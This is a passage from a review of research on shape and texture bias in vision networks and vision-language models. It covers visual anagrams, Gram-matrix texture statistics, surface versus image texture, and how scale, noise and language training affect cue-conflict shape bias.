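Doshi and colleagues designed a test that cannot be solved from local patches alone. They made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, arranged one way to form, say, a wolf and another way to form an elephant.

They made these visual anagrams with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for the first animal and once, with the patches rearranged, for the second. The researchers put the second estimate back into the original order and combined it with the first, so that the same patches gradually came to suit both animals.

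The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A system that detected the patches but ignored their arrangement would give both pictures the same answer, so it would score zero.

| Network | Training | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets | ImageNet labels | 1% to 6% |
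| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 78% |

The best networks came close to the human score. The two versions of ViT-B/16 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%), but one succeeded on more than three times as many anagrams as the other. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a weak indicator of whether a network uses the arrangement of parts.

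In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) described their earlier work as showing that convolutional networks have no sensitivity to global object shape. The anagram results suggest that ResNet-50 has some. It named both pictures correctly in 12 of the 72 pairs. If its successes on the two pictures of a pair were independent, that score would require naming about 41% of single pictures correctly, well above the 11% expected from guessing. It might have used patterns that form where patches meet, but BagNets could also use those patterns, and they did little better than chance.

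Methods that raise shape bias barely affected the new score. These included training on repainted photographs and adversarial training, in which a network learns from images slightly altered to mislead it. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the new score was 0.64. Some networks evidently follow outline rather than texture when the two conflict, but do poorly when they can identify an object only by the arrangement of its parts.

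The researchers also examined how the successful networks combine the patches. The score dropped sharply when they let each patch in DINOv2's middle layers exchange information only with patches at most one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when they allowed only longer-range exchanges. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *When Models See Wholes* that high-scoring networks retain each patch's position into their deeper layers, while information from distant patches changes how the networks represent that patch's content.

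The networks' internal responses support the same conclusion. In the last layers of EVA-CLIP, responses to pictures of two different animals were no more similar when the pictures were made from the same patches than when they were made from different patches. In ResNet-50, shared patches made responses more similar all the way through to the last layer. The high-scoring networks had therefore reorganised the information by whole animal, which a final classifier could not have done just by finding a few convenient clues.

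### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues propose replacing cue conflict with REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that each show only one cue. Ten shape categories, such as clock and hourglass, appear as white contours on black. Ten texture categories, such as strawberry and brain coral, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, a much smaller difference than on the cue conflict images.

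The new score is 1 divided by the right answer's position in the network's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so a right answer in second place scores 1/2 and one in hundredth place scores 1/100. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the contour images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the patch images.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, but its shape bias on the cue conflict images was only 22%. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, roughly as expected for a network that cannot detect an outline.

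The separate scores also show that shape bias can be misleading. The strongest adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias above 70%, but its shape sensitivity fell to 0.43. The network followed shape more often when shape and texture conflicted, even though it had become worse at recognising shapes.

However, REFINED-BIAS's separate scores for shape and texture are useful measures of ability, but they don't measure preference directly. A network with equal scores could still have a texture bias. It might recognise hourglasses by shape as well as it recognises strawberries by texture, yet classify an hourglass with a strawberry's texture as a strawberry. Kim and colleagues also chose categories in which one cue is especially distinctive. When they used less distinctive categories, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. They argue that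 the benchmark is more faithful partly because its results match what they expected each training method to do.

### Whether local shape is more distal than texture

If much of the supposed texture bias is dependence on local shape, ordinary networks do not ignore shape. Two parts of the original finding still hold. Networks with basic training can classify many photographs from small regions, and they use the arrangement of those regions less than people do. Both have some parallel in human vision. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* cites evidence that people recognise familiar objects from small patches, and that children begin to recognise objects by global shape only at 18 to 24 months.

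The new description does not by itself show that the networks represent scenes. A short curve in an image is a proximal pattern, just as a patch of fur is. The curve may come from the edge of an ear, a shadow or a painted line, and a network can respond to it without distinguishing between these sources.

Some properties of contours are a better guide to objects. A straight edge projects a straight line from almost any viewpoint, whereas the round rim of a coin usually projects an ellipse. Vision scientists call properties such as straightness non-accidental, because they rarely appear in an image by coincidence. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that convolutional networks were sensitive to such properties without any training aimed at shape. The networks could build shape constancy from this sensitivity,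 but the finding doesn't show that they have done so.

Figure-ground organisation, the division of an image into object and background, comes closer to a distal property because it concerns how surfaces are arranged in the scene. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that probes, classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, could recover this division in most of the vision transformers tested. For several of them, randomising the textures did not reduce the probes' accuracy. These transformers therefore encode information about the layout of objects that doesn't depend on particular surface patterns, although probes cannot show that the networks use it to classify images.

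The anagrams show that some networks use the arrangement of parts, but a network that had only memorised flat layouts could pass both this test and the cue conflict test. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their contour images may not capture three-dimensional form or the effects of viewpoint.

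## Whether texture belongs to surfaces or to images

The wrinkles in an elephant's skin belong to the elephant as much as its outline does, so a network that relies on them might be responding to something in the scene. Whether it is depends partly on what "texture" means. The word can refer to the physical grain or pattern of a surface, such as fur, bark or woven cloth, or to a region of an image with uniform statistics.

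The psychologist James Gibson (1971), in the unpublished manuscript *On the Distinction between Objects and Substances*, used "texture" in the physical sense, as a property of surfaces. He described a surface as the boundary between a substance and the medium in which an observer moves. Its texture and colour depend on the substance, while its layout (its curvature, slant and edges) can vary independently of both.

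Research on texture bias formally defines texture as a property of images. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", which means that measurements such as average brightness, or the frequency of edges at each orientation, are much the same throughout the region. But their best-known example, elephant skin, suggests that texture is a property of physical surfaces.

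Surface texture and image texture can differ. Geirhos and colleagues count a photograph of many bottles side by side as a texture, but not a photograph of just one bottle. The bottles are not the texture of any surface in the scene. A polka-dot tablecloth has a uniform surface texture, but in a photograph taken from one end, the far dots are smaller and closer together, so the image statistics are not uniform.

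### What the Gram matrix keeps

The statistical definition has an exact form in the method behind the cue conflict images. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a texture by the correlations between a trained network's filters. Each filter in a layer gives one number at each position in the image. If *F*ᵢₖ is the response of filter *i* at position *k*, then the Gram matrix of the layer has the entries

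*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ.

Suppose a layer has two filters and four positions. The first filter's responses are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the second's are 1, 0, 0, 1. Then *G*₁₁ = 2 and *G*₂₂ = 2, because each filter responds at two positions, and *G*₁₂ = 1, because they respond together only at the first. If we reorder the positions as third, first, fourth, second, the responses become 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0. Each filter still responds twice and they still respond together once, so the matrix is the same. Shuffling one filter's responses without the other's could change *G*₁₂. The matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where.

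Gatys and colleagues made new samples of a texture by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the image's Gram matrices matched those of the original. When they matched several layers of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, the results were almost indistinguishable from many natural textures. The method sometimes failed on very regular structures such as brick walls. Given a photograph of an ordinary scene, it kept small regions intact but lost their overall arrangement.

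They also trained a linear classifier to name ImageNet objects from the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer alone. Its five best guesses included the right category 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. This is often cited as evidence that texture is enough to recognise objects, but that is true only if texture is defined rather broadly. Filters late in the network respond to large areas of the image, so a single response may reflect a whole head or wheel. The matrix therefore keeps the arrangement of the eyes and ears within a head, even though it discards the head's location. A few of the network's filters also respond only along the borders of the image, so the matrix retains some information about position.

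### The same cloth from farther away

A Gram matrix describes an image of a surface, and it changes when the view changes. Take a striped cloth that fills the picture, one filter that responds to wide stripes in the image, and another that responds to stripes half as wide. In this idealised example, each filter's response is 1 or 0 at four positions:

| What the picture shows | Wide-stripe filter | Narrow-stripe filter | *G*₁₁ | *G*₂₂ | *G*₁₂ |
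|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cloth nearby, facing the camera | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The cloth twice as far away | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The cloth receding from near to far | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A flat patchwork of two striped cloths | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first three rows show one surface texture with three different matrices, while the last two show different scenes with the same matrix. A system limited to this statistic would treat one cloth as three textures. It couldn't correct the mistake, because the statistic discards the order of the responses, which was the evidence that the cloth recedes. Real networks are less limited, since a later filter might respond to the change in stripe width.

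Gibson thought this kind of change was central to vision. His unpublished *Outline of Present Evidence for a Stimulus Information Theory* lists a continuous increase in texture density as specifying a receding surface, and a sudden jump in density as specifying an edge in depth. The texture here is in the light. In another unpublished manuscript, *Note on Structure in the Optic Array* (Gibson, 1963), he suggested that light with enough texture gives an impression of a hard, opaque surface at a slant, although he did not yet consider the experiments on slant decisive.

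Texture gradients also reduce the ambiguity of a single ellipse, such as the one a tilted coin projects. A field of ellipses is much more informative if the dots on the surface are roughly alike, because differences between the ellipses must then come from distance and slant. A visual system that uses the gradient has to separate the pattern on the surface from the pattern in the image.

### Is elephant skin a distal property?

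Gibson's account gives a good argument that texture belongs to surfaces. He wrote that a surface's texture and colour persist through most events, while its shape persists only if the substance is solid or nothing disturbs it. Milk, for example, looks the same after someone pours it, even though its shape has changed. An object has a characteristic texture, colour and solid shape, but its silhouette changes as the observer walks around it, because different edges hide what is behind them. When a cat curls up, its outline changes completely and its fur hardly changes at all. If a network responds to the scene by tracking what stays constant, then fur may be a better thing to track than the flat outline that the cue conflict test rewards.

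Research on material perception supports this. In *On seeing stuff*, the vision scientist Edward Adelson (2001) complained that researchers had studied object perception at length and material perception rather little, though materials matter greatly to people. In a talk of the same title, he said that objects are things but are made of stuff. Seeing that a cup is leather or plastic is as much an achievement as seeing that it is a cup. On this view, a texture-biased network may be identifying the material when the experimenter asked for the object.

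The reply is that a distal cause is not enough, because every image pattern has some cause in the scene. The network also has to treat the skin as the same across changes of distance, slant and lighting. Adelson's own findings can be used to support either side. His group found that certain image statistics correlate with gloss, including skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution. Glossy surfaces often have a few small, very bright highlights, which would skew the distribution of filter responses. Adelson suggested that early vision has mechanisms sensitive to such statistics. If so, a simple measurement on the image can provide information about a surface, but a system that used only that measurement would misjudge gloss whenever something else produced the same skew.

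Human vision seems to do more than this, though not perfectly. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) draw on reviews by the vision scientist Roland Fleming to note that reflectance, shape, lighting and viewpoint jointly determine how a material looks, so the image alone leaves the material ambiguous. People's judgements nevertheless stay fairly stable, although they fail in regular ways. Some experiments found only limited constancy for gloss, with different people making similar mistakes, and others found that changing the lighting can make a metal surface look non-metallic.

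Human performance is a reasonable standard for networks too, but the cue conflict images cannot show whether a network meets it. Style transfer applies the elephant's skin texture at one scale, without wrapping it around the cat's body, so no real surface would look like the result from any viewpoint.

### Slant from polka dots

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, tested whether vision-language models use texture to recover the orientation of a surface. Each picture showed two flat surfaces covered in polka dots and joined at a fold, which pointed either towards the viewer like a ridge or away like a valley. There was no shading, colour or outline to help. The researchers combined ten slants, ten fields of view (the angle the picture takes up at the eye) and the two kinds of fold, with 12 random arrangements of dots for each. They used 2,000 of the pictures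 for training and 400 for testing.

The design separates a property of the image from a property of the scene. Optical slant corresponds directly to the texture gradient. Physical slant, which the models had to report, is the surface's real angle away from facing the viewer:

physical slant = optical slant − *s* × (field of view)/4,

where *s* is +1 for a ridge and −1 for a valley. With an optical slant of 45° and a field of view of 40°, a ridge has a physical slant of 35° and a valley one of 55°.

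The human figures come from earlier experiments with similar displays. People underestimated slant, reporting about 56% of the true value for regular dots. They told ridges from valleys about 86% of the time, but did no better than chance when the field of view was only 5°. Their errors varied smoothly with the picture, and they saw ridges as steeper than equally slanted valleys. Convolutional networks trained only to reconstruct such pictures had shown similar biases, while networks trained on the true slants had not.

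The vision-language models behaved quite differently. Zhang and colleagues tested six open model families and then 12 further models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7. The answers clustered at a few values, usually −45°, 0° or 45°. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45°, a valley, for 301 of the 400 pictures. Across the 12 models, the answers accounted for 4% of the variation in true slant on average and never more than 16%, and accuracy on ridges and valleys was between 46% and 58%. For the six families, neither rewording the question nor adding four labelled examples helped.

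Zhang and colleagues argue that the models encode the slant but fail to express it in their text output. They trained linear probes on the visual information that three smaller models pass to their language component. The probes predicted physical slant with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.83 to 0.89 and average errors of 10° to 15°.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers gave valleys negative slants and ridges positive ones, so most of the variation is between the two kinds of fold. On these pictures, a rule that only told ridges from valleys and gave the average slant for each would have an *R*² of about 0.93 and an average error of about 10°. None of the probes clearly beat it. The probes do show that the models encode optical slant finely, with an *R*² of 0.99 after the first layer of one model's vision component, and that the direction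 of the fold becomes easy to read in later layers. Fold direction is a fact about the scene, so the models had some information about surface layout that their answers did not express.

Training a small Qwen model on the task produced better evidence. After 100 passes through the labelled pictures, its average error fell from 48.3° to 4.7°, well below what the ridge-or-valley rule could achieve, and it identified the fold correctly 96.8% of the time. Its answers still clustered, though more finely. The test pictures had new dots but repeated the slants and fields of view used in training, and every surface was polka-dotted. The model can therefore learn to get slant from texture, but it is unclear whether it could do the same with bark or fur.

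### Matching textures, materials and shapes

Another task, besides recovering slant from texture, is recognising the same texture on a different object. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) tested this in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, using a collection called LAS&T. Each test used 500 images, each with four panels. The model had to pick which of the other three panels showed the same texture, material or shape as the first, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

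For flat textures, the researchers filled a shape with a pattern taken from a photograph and placed it on a black or patterned background. For materials, they rendered three-dimensional objects with realistic surfaces and lighting. The shape tests kept the shape and changed its orientation, surface and background. Some of the flat shapes were outlines of familiar things such as cars and cats. Others were abstract patches of similar brightness or colour that a program picked out in photographs, and most of them matched no nameable object. The table gives accuracy when everything except the target property could change.

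| Observer | Flat texture | Material on 3D object | Abstract flat shape | Familiar flat shape | 3D shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 91% | 79% | 91% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 82% | 83% | 92% | 88% |
| Grok-2 | 82% | 87% | 77% | 85% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 66% | 72% | 78% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 63% | 79% | 69% |
| People | 98% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

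GPT-4o nearly matched people on materials but not on flat textures, which people found easier. Eppel and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen many more real materials than abstract patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 94% of the flat textures when every panel had the same shape and a black background, 30 percentage points more than in the hardest version. Its explanations and those of other models sometimes described features of the background or outline as part of the texture.

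In the flat texture test, the pattern is a picture laid over a shape, possibly rotated, so matching it requires recognising an image texture amid distractions. The material test comes closer to testing constancy because it changes the lighting and the curvature of the surface. But its wrong panels show randomly chosen materials, which a model could often reject by colour alone.

Every model in the table did worse on abstract shapes than on familiar ones. Eppel and colleagues infer that the models convert shapes into something like verbal descriptions. To support this, they had GPT-4o describe each panel separately and a second model choose an answer from the descriptions alone. The second model scored 77% on the abstract shapes, almost the same as the 79% GPT-4o scored with the images. Similar scores don't prove that the two methods use the same information. The familiar shapes were also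 simpler, which could explain part of the gap between familiar and abstract shapes. Small networks trained for these tasks scored 93% or more on all five, so the images contained enough information to solve them.

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues gave 12 open models and 420 people a harder test of judging materials. They rendered objects in 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting, and chose many difficult comparisons. In the simplest task, an observer saw a reference object and picked which of two others had the same material. People were right 80.2% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 77.0% of the time. The model did slightly better than people when only the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%), but worse when only the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%).

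That is fairly strong evidence of partial constancy for materials, and its limit can be described in terms of the scene, since the model copes with new lighting better than with new shapes. The researchers caution that their artificial shapes may have exaggerated the difficulty with shape. Another task gives a reason for doubt, because Qwen3.8-27B's judgements of sameness were less closely tied to its judgements of appearance than people's were. Observers first said whether two objects had the same material, then compared their gloss and metallic look. Among pairs whose surface properties did differ, when Qwen3.8-27B reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look, it had already called the materials the same 39.5% of the time, compared with 14% for people.

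### Coarse cloth far away, fine cloth nearby

None of these studies set surface texture against image texture, but an experiment could. It would use two cloths alike in colour and weave, a coarse one with threads 2 millimetres wide and a fine one with threads 1 millimetre wide. The coarse threads photographed from 2 metres are as wide in the image as the fine threads photographed from 1 metre. Given a picture of the coarse cloth at 2 metres, the network would have to choose between the fine cloth at 1 metre, which matches its image texture, and the coarse cloth at 1 metre, which matches its surface texture. Furniture or a tiled floor in each picture would make the distance visible.

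A network that matches image textures should choose the fine cloth, while one that represents surface texture should choose the coarse cloth, much as the frogs responded to the size of an object rather than the size of its image. A network that represents surface texture should also succeed at new distances, at a slant, under different lamps and with materials absent from its training. If it fails these tests, it may only have learned a list of the ways each cloth can look.

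If the experimenters leave the cloth's pixels unchanged but alter the floor so that the cloth appears twice as far away, a network that combines the threads' width in the image with an estimate of distance should mistakenly judge the threads to be about twice as wide. If it makes this error regularly, and the error grows with the apparent distance, it is using the image texture as evidence about a surface.

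## How scale and language training changed shape bias

In 2018, people had a shape bias of 96% on the cue conflict images, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. By 2023, a large vision transformer had reached 87%, and an image generator used as a classifier 99%. On this measure, the gap between people and networks closed in five years. But the newer systems differ from ResNet-50 in architecture, training images and how they produce an answer, and a network's score can rise without the network getting better at recognising shape.

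### Seventeen kinds of altered image

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images. The sets included sketches, silhouettes, repainted photographs, the cue conflict images, and photographs that were blurred, rotated, noisy or low in contrast. For comparison, 90 people completed 85,120 trials, usually seeing each image for 200 milliseconds before choosing one of 16 categories.

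A larger training set helped more than anything else. ResNet-50 averaged 56% accuracy on the altered images after training on ImageNet, and 68% after training that drew on 940 million pictures. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, reached 83% and easily beat the human participants. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because people saw each image only briefly and such large training sets probably contain some grey or low-contrast pictures.

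Two observers with equal accuracy may still find different images hard. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share their accuracies would produce if their errors were independent. If two observers are each right on 80% of images, their expected agreement is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84%, their error consistency is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

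CLIP's error consistency with people was 0.28, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50 and 0.17 for the very accurate Noisy Student. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict images and blurred photographs, but not on the other 12 image sets.

Geirhos and colleagues suspect that a network's errors depend largely on the shortcuts available in its training images. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different architectures trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. The figure was 0.10 for two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on repainted photographs. On silhouettes, however, the two pairs had nearly equal error consistency.

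The study also found that shape bias can rise while tolerance of distortion falls. Among five versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, shape bias increased with stronger training, but average accuracy on the altered images was 54.5% with the weakest training and 50.1% with the strongest. Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

### From 22% to 99%

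CLIP classifies a picture by choosing which of several short texts, such as "a photo of a cat", fits it best. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reported a shape bias of about 60% for a version built on a large vision transformer, ViT-L/14, and rewording the texts hardly changed this. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported 80% with one text per category and 57% with 80 texts per category. The two groups may have tested different versions of CLIP, since Jaini and colleagues describe theirs as ViT-L/14 but label it ViT-B in their detailed results. The 80% figure is probably less representative, because CLIP's accuracy on the altered images was much lower with one text per category (55%) than with 80 (71%).

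Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable connections, on about 4 billion labelled images. They then trained it further on ImageNet at three image sizes. The version trained on images 384 pixels wide had a shape bias of 87%, the highest of any network at the time.

Jaini and colleagues obtained even higher scores by turning text-to-image generators into classifiers. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which are diffusion models, they added noise to a test image and had the model reconstruct it once for each category, using text that named the category. They repeated this with different amounts of noise and chose the category whose reconstructions were closest to the original on average. A third generator, Parti, builds an image piece by piece and can directly compute the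 probability of an image given each text.

| Observer | Score published | Main training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2018 | | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 2018 | ImageNet labels | 22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2024 | 14 million labelled images | 45% |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14 | 2024 | 400 million captioned images | 60% |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 4 billion labelled images | 87% |
| Parti | 2023 | Generating images from text | 92% |
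| Stable Diffusion | 2023 | Generating images from text | 93% |
| Imagen | 2023 | Generating images from text | 99% |

Individual people scored between 92% and 99%, so all three generators fall within the human range. Imagen had an unusual advantage because the researchers used only its first stage, which works on 64-by-64-pixel images. Shrinking a picture to that size removes much of its fine texture. But low resolution cannot explain all three scores, since Parti received images 256 pixels wide and Stable Diffusion received images 512 pixels wide.

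The answer format can also affect the score. Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in 4% of cue conflict images and the texture in 21% when all 1,000 categories were available, compared with 20% and 30% when the options were restricted. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias of the same networks on the same images is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second. Although all the scores in the table come from a choice among 16 categories, CLIP and the generators receive the 16 names directly, whereas researchers have to convert an ImageNet network's 1,000 scores into 16.

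### Separating the causes

Several comparisons keep most of the possible causes fixed:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then with CLIP's method | Type of network | Pictures and kind of supervision | 22% → 21% |
| CLIP with ResNet-50, then with ViT-L/14 | Training method | Architecture and size | 21% → 60% |
| CLIP before and after further training on ImageNet | Architecture and earlier training | Last stage of training | 60% → 32% |
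| ResNet-50 without and with noise in training | Architecture, photographs and labels | Noise and length of training | 21% → 57% |

Training ResNet-50 with CLIP's method, which uses captions instead of labels and far more pictures, did not raise its shape bias, so captions and a large data set are not enough for that architecture. Language isn't necessary for a high shape bias either, since ViT-22B has one and was trained on labels.

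With the same method, the vision transformer scored about 40 percentage points higher than ResNet-50, but it is also a larger network. Attention alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because Hermann and colleagues found no improvement from replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The gain probably comes from combining a transformer with much more data. Larger networks don't always score higher, though. Gavrikov and colleagues tested two relatives of CLIP, and the one with 8 billion connections had a shape bias of 57% to 58%, compared with 62% to 66% for the one with 5 billion.

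Further training on ImageNet shifted CLIP's answers from shape to texture without making it worse at recognising the images. Shape answers fell from roughly 50% of images to 27%, while texture answers rose from 34% to 56%. CLIP named one or the other in about 83% of images both before and after. A fairly short last stage of training can evidently reverse a network's preference. But ImageNet labels do not always produce a texture bias, since ViT-22B had an 87% shape bias after its own further training on ImageNet.

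Noise greatly increased shape bias without any new pictures, captions or change of architecture. Jaini and colleagues added diffusion-style noise to a ResNet-50's training photographs and trained the network for longer. Its shape bias was 57% on ordinary cue conflict images and 78% when the test images were noisy too. This suggests that noise accounts for a good part of the high scores of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. It doesn't explain Parti's 92%, because Parti is not a diffusion model.

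The effect of generative training itself is harder to isolate because the three generators differ from the other networks, and from each other, in size, data, resolution and text encoder. Jaini and colleagues also tested two models trained on another generative task, writing image captions. Both had a higher shape bias than most ordinary classifiers but a lower one than the image generators.

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), Gowda, Jain and colleagues tested the effect of language without captioned pictures. They trained vision networks on labelled photographs and used a language model, which they left unchanged, in two ways. In the first method, if the language model represents the descriptions of two categories as similar, training pushes the vision network to represent pictures of those categories as similar too. The second method passes the vision network's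 output through a block from the language model before the final classification.

Both methods shifted answers markedly from texture to shape. The researchers made their own cue conflict images from a collection of small photographs, so the results are not comparable with the human 96%. The first method is the better test of language because it adds only a training target and leaves the classifier's architecture unchanged. Showing that the meaning of the descriptions matters would require a control with scrambled descriptions, since any extra target might have some effect.

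### Two cues in one encoder

Chat models add a language model after the image encoder, which gives language a second way to influence the answer. Gavrikov and colleagues tested 23 vision-language models, asking them either to choose among 16 lettered options or to describe the picture briefly. The 19 models that followed the multiple-choice instructions had an average shape bias of 61.6% on that task, and 12 of them scored above the 60% of the CLIP encoder that many such models use. On descriptions, the same 19 averaged 63.9%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not describe chat models released in 2026.

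The language model changed many individual answers but did not consistently favour shape or texture. When Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 of the models with their own encoders, five had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points and averaged almost zero. In one family of models, training the language model as well as the connection to the encoder made little difference to the shape bias of the descriptions (61.4% against 61.8%).

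GPT-4V was an outlier, with a shape bias of 47.9% on the multiple-choice task and 53.6% on descriptions. It refused to answer about a tenth of the multiple-choice questions, but these refusals don't explain its low score because the calculation leaves them out. On the description task, 60.4% of its descriptions named none of the categories. Excluding these descriptions raised its shape bias to 62.9%, close to that of other models, so much of the difference on this task came from how categories were assigned to vague text.

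Gavrikov and colleagues argue that the encoder supplies both shape and texture cues and the language model selects between them. In a typical design, the encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors without access to the question, and the language model then processes the vectors and the question together. For a cat with elephant skin, the vectors might support "cat" with strength 5 and "elephant" with strength 4, so the model answers "cat". If a question about texture adds 2 to the support for "elephant", the answer changes to "elephant", even though the encoder's output is the same.

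The researchers tested this by changing the question. They asked models to identify the primary shape or the primary texture, and then had another language model search for more effective wordings, giving it the score after each attempt. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, compared with 68% for the neutral question. The share of answers that matched either cue stayed roughly the same. If it stayed at 89%, as with the neutral question, the wordings that gave 49% and 72% must have produced different answers for at least a fifth of the images. For those images, the encoder's output must have contained enough information for both answers. For the rest, the encoder may have preserved only one cue, or the search may not have found a wording that brought out the other.

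Prompts lowered the shape bias much more than they raised it, and they never produced a strong preference for texture. The search for prompts used the same images as the final test, so the range of shape bias it found may not hold for new images. People are similarly hard to steer. Those told to answer by texture in the 2018 experiment still had a shape bias of about 70%.

Another argument for selection by the language model is that three models usually gave almost all their confidence to a single option. This is weak evidence by itself, because the standard conversion from scores to confidences exaggerates differences. With only two options, scores of 10 and 6 become confidences of 98% and 2%. The rankings from one model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, are stronger evidence, because its top two choices were the shape and texture categories in only 17.7% of cases. The category for the losing cue was usually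 not even the second choice, but this doesn't show whether the cue was lost in the language model or earlier.

In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) examined how chat models extend new categories. In one task, a model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then had to label a yellow cube. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude tended to go by shape rather than colour, and in the labelling tasks this tendency was stronger with photographs than with written descriptions. In the descriptions, the feature mentioned first had more influence. The models therefore treated a photograph differently from a short description of it. The objects were simple coloured solids, so the results do not show how the models weigh shape against texture.

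### Shape bias and the scene

A network's shape bias can rise without the network becoming better at recovering the shape of objects, so a higher score alone is not evidence that it represents them. Gavrikov and colleagues raised the shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT 7B from 59% to 89.5% by adding noise to the test images, and lowered it to 8.4% by cutting the images into small squares and shuffling them. The noise hid the textures more than the outlines, and the shuffling did the opposite. The model was the same throughout, so its ability to represent objects cannot have changed.

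The ResNet-50 trained with diffusion noise also shows that a high shape bias does not guarantee human-like recognition. When the researchers added noise during testing as well, its shape bias was 78%, but its average accuracy on the 17 sets of altered images was 43%, compared with 56% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its errors also matched people's slightly less well than the ordinary network's did. Jaini and colleagues think that training with noise makes networks ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns. Across the models they compared, those with a higher shape bias tended to recognise blurred photographs better (a correlation of 0.59). Imagen was as good as people on blurred photographs but much worse on images that kept only the fine detail.

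Coarse patterns of light and dark are still proximal features of the image. A network that relies on them can follow the cat's outline when its skin texture changes, and tolerate blur and some kinds of noise, without recovering the cat's solid shape. The networks Gowda and colleagues trained also still depended heavily on background. In a test with water birds pasted onto pictures of land, an ordinary network classified 12.5% of the birds correctly. The two forms of language guidance raised this only to 18% and 20%.

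Some findings suggest that larger networks and generators represent more than coarse outlines. People can see a well-known drawing as either a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right. When Jaini and colleagues prompted generators to reconstruct the drawing as one animal or the other, the animal appeared in the position and pose that people see. The prompt named the animal, but the generator still had to identify which lines could be a beak and which could be ears.

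Dehghani and colleagues looked more directly for information about the scene by testing whether distance could be predicted from ViT-22B's internal activity. They left the network unchanged and trained a linear readout to predict the distance to each point in a street scene, using laser measurements as the correct answers. The predictions were within a factor of 1.25 of the measured distance for 78% of points, compared with 65% for a smaller vision transformer trained on less data. Distance is a property of the scene, and the network had learned only from category labels. However, points lower in a street photograph are usually nearer to the camera, so part of this success may come from position in the image. Researchers could measure how much by testing the readout on photographs taken from unusual heights or angles.

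Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti have a human-like shape bias, but all three did considerably worse than people on rotated photographs, even though rotating a photograph changes neither the object's shape nor its texture. The models also had trouble drawing an upside-down dog when asked.

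## Familiar objects in unusual poses

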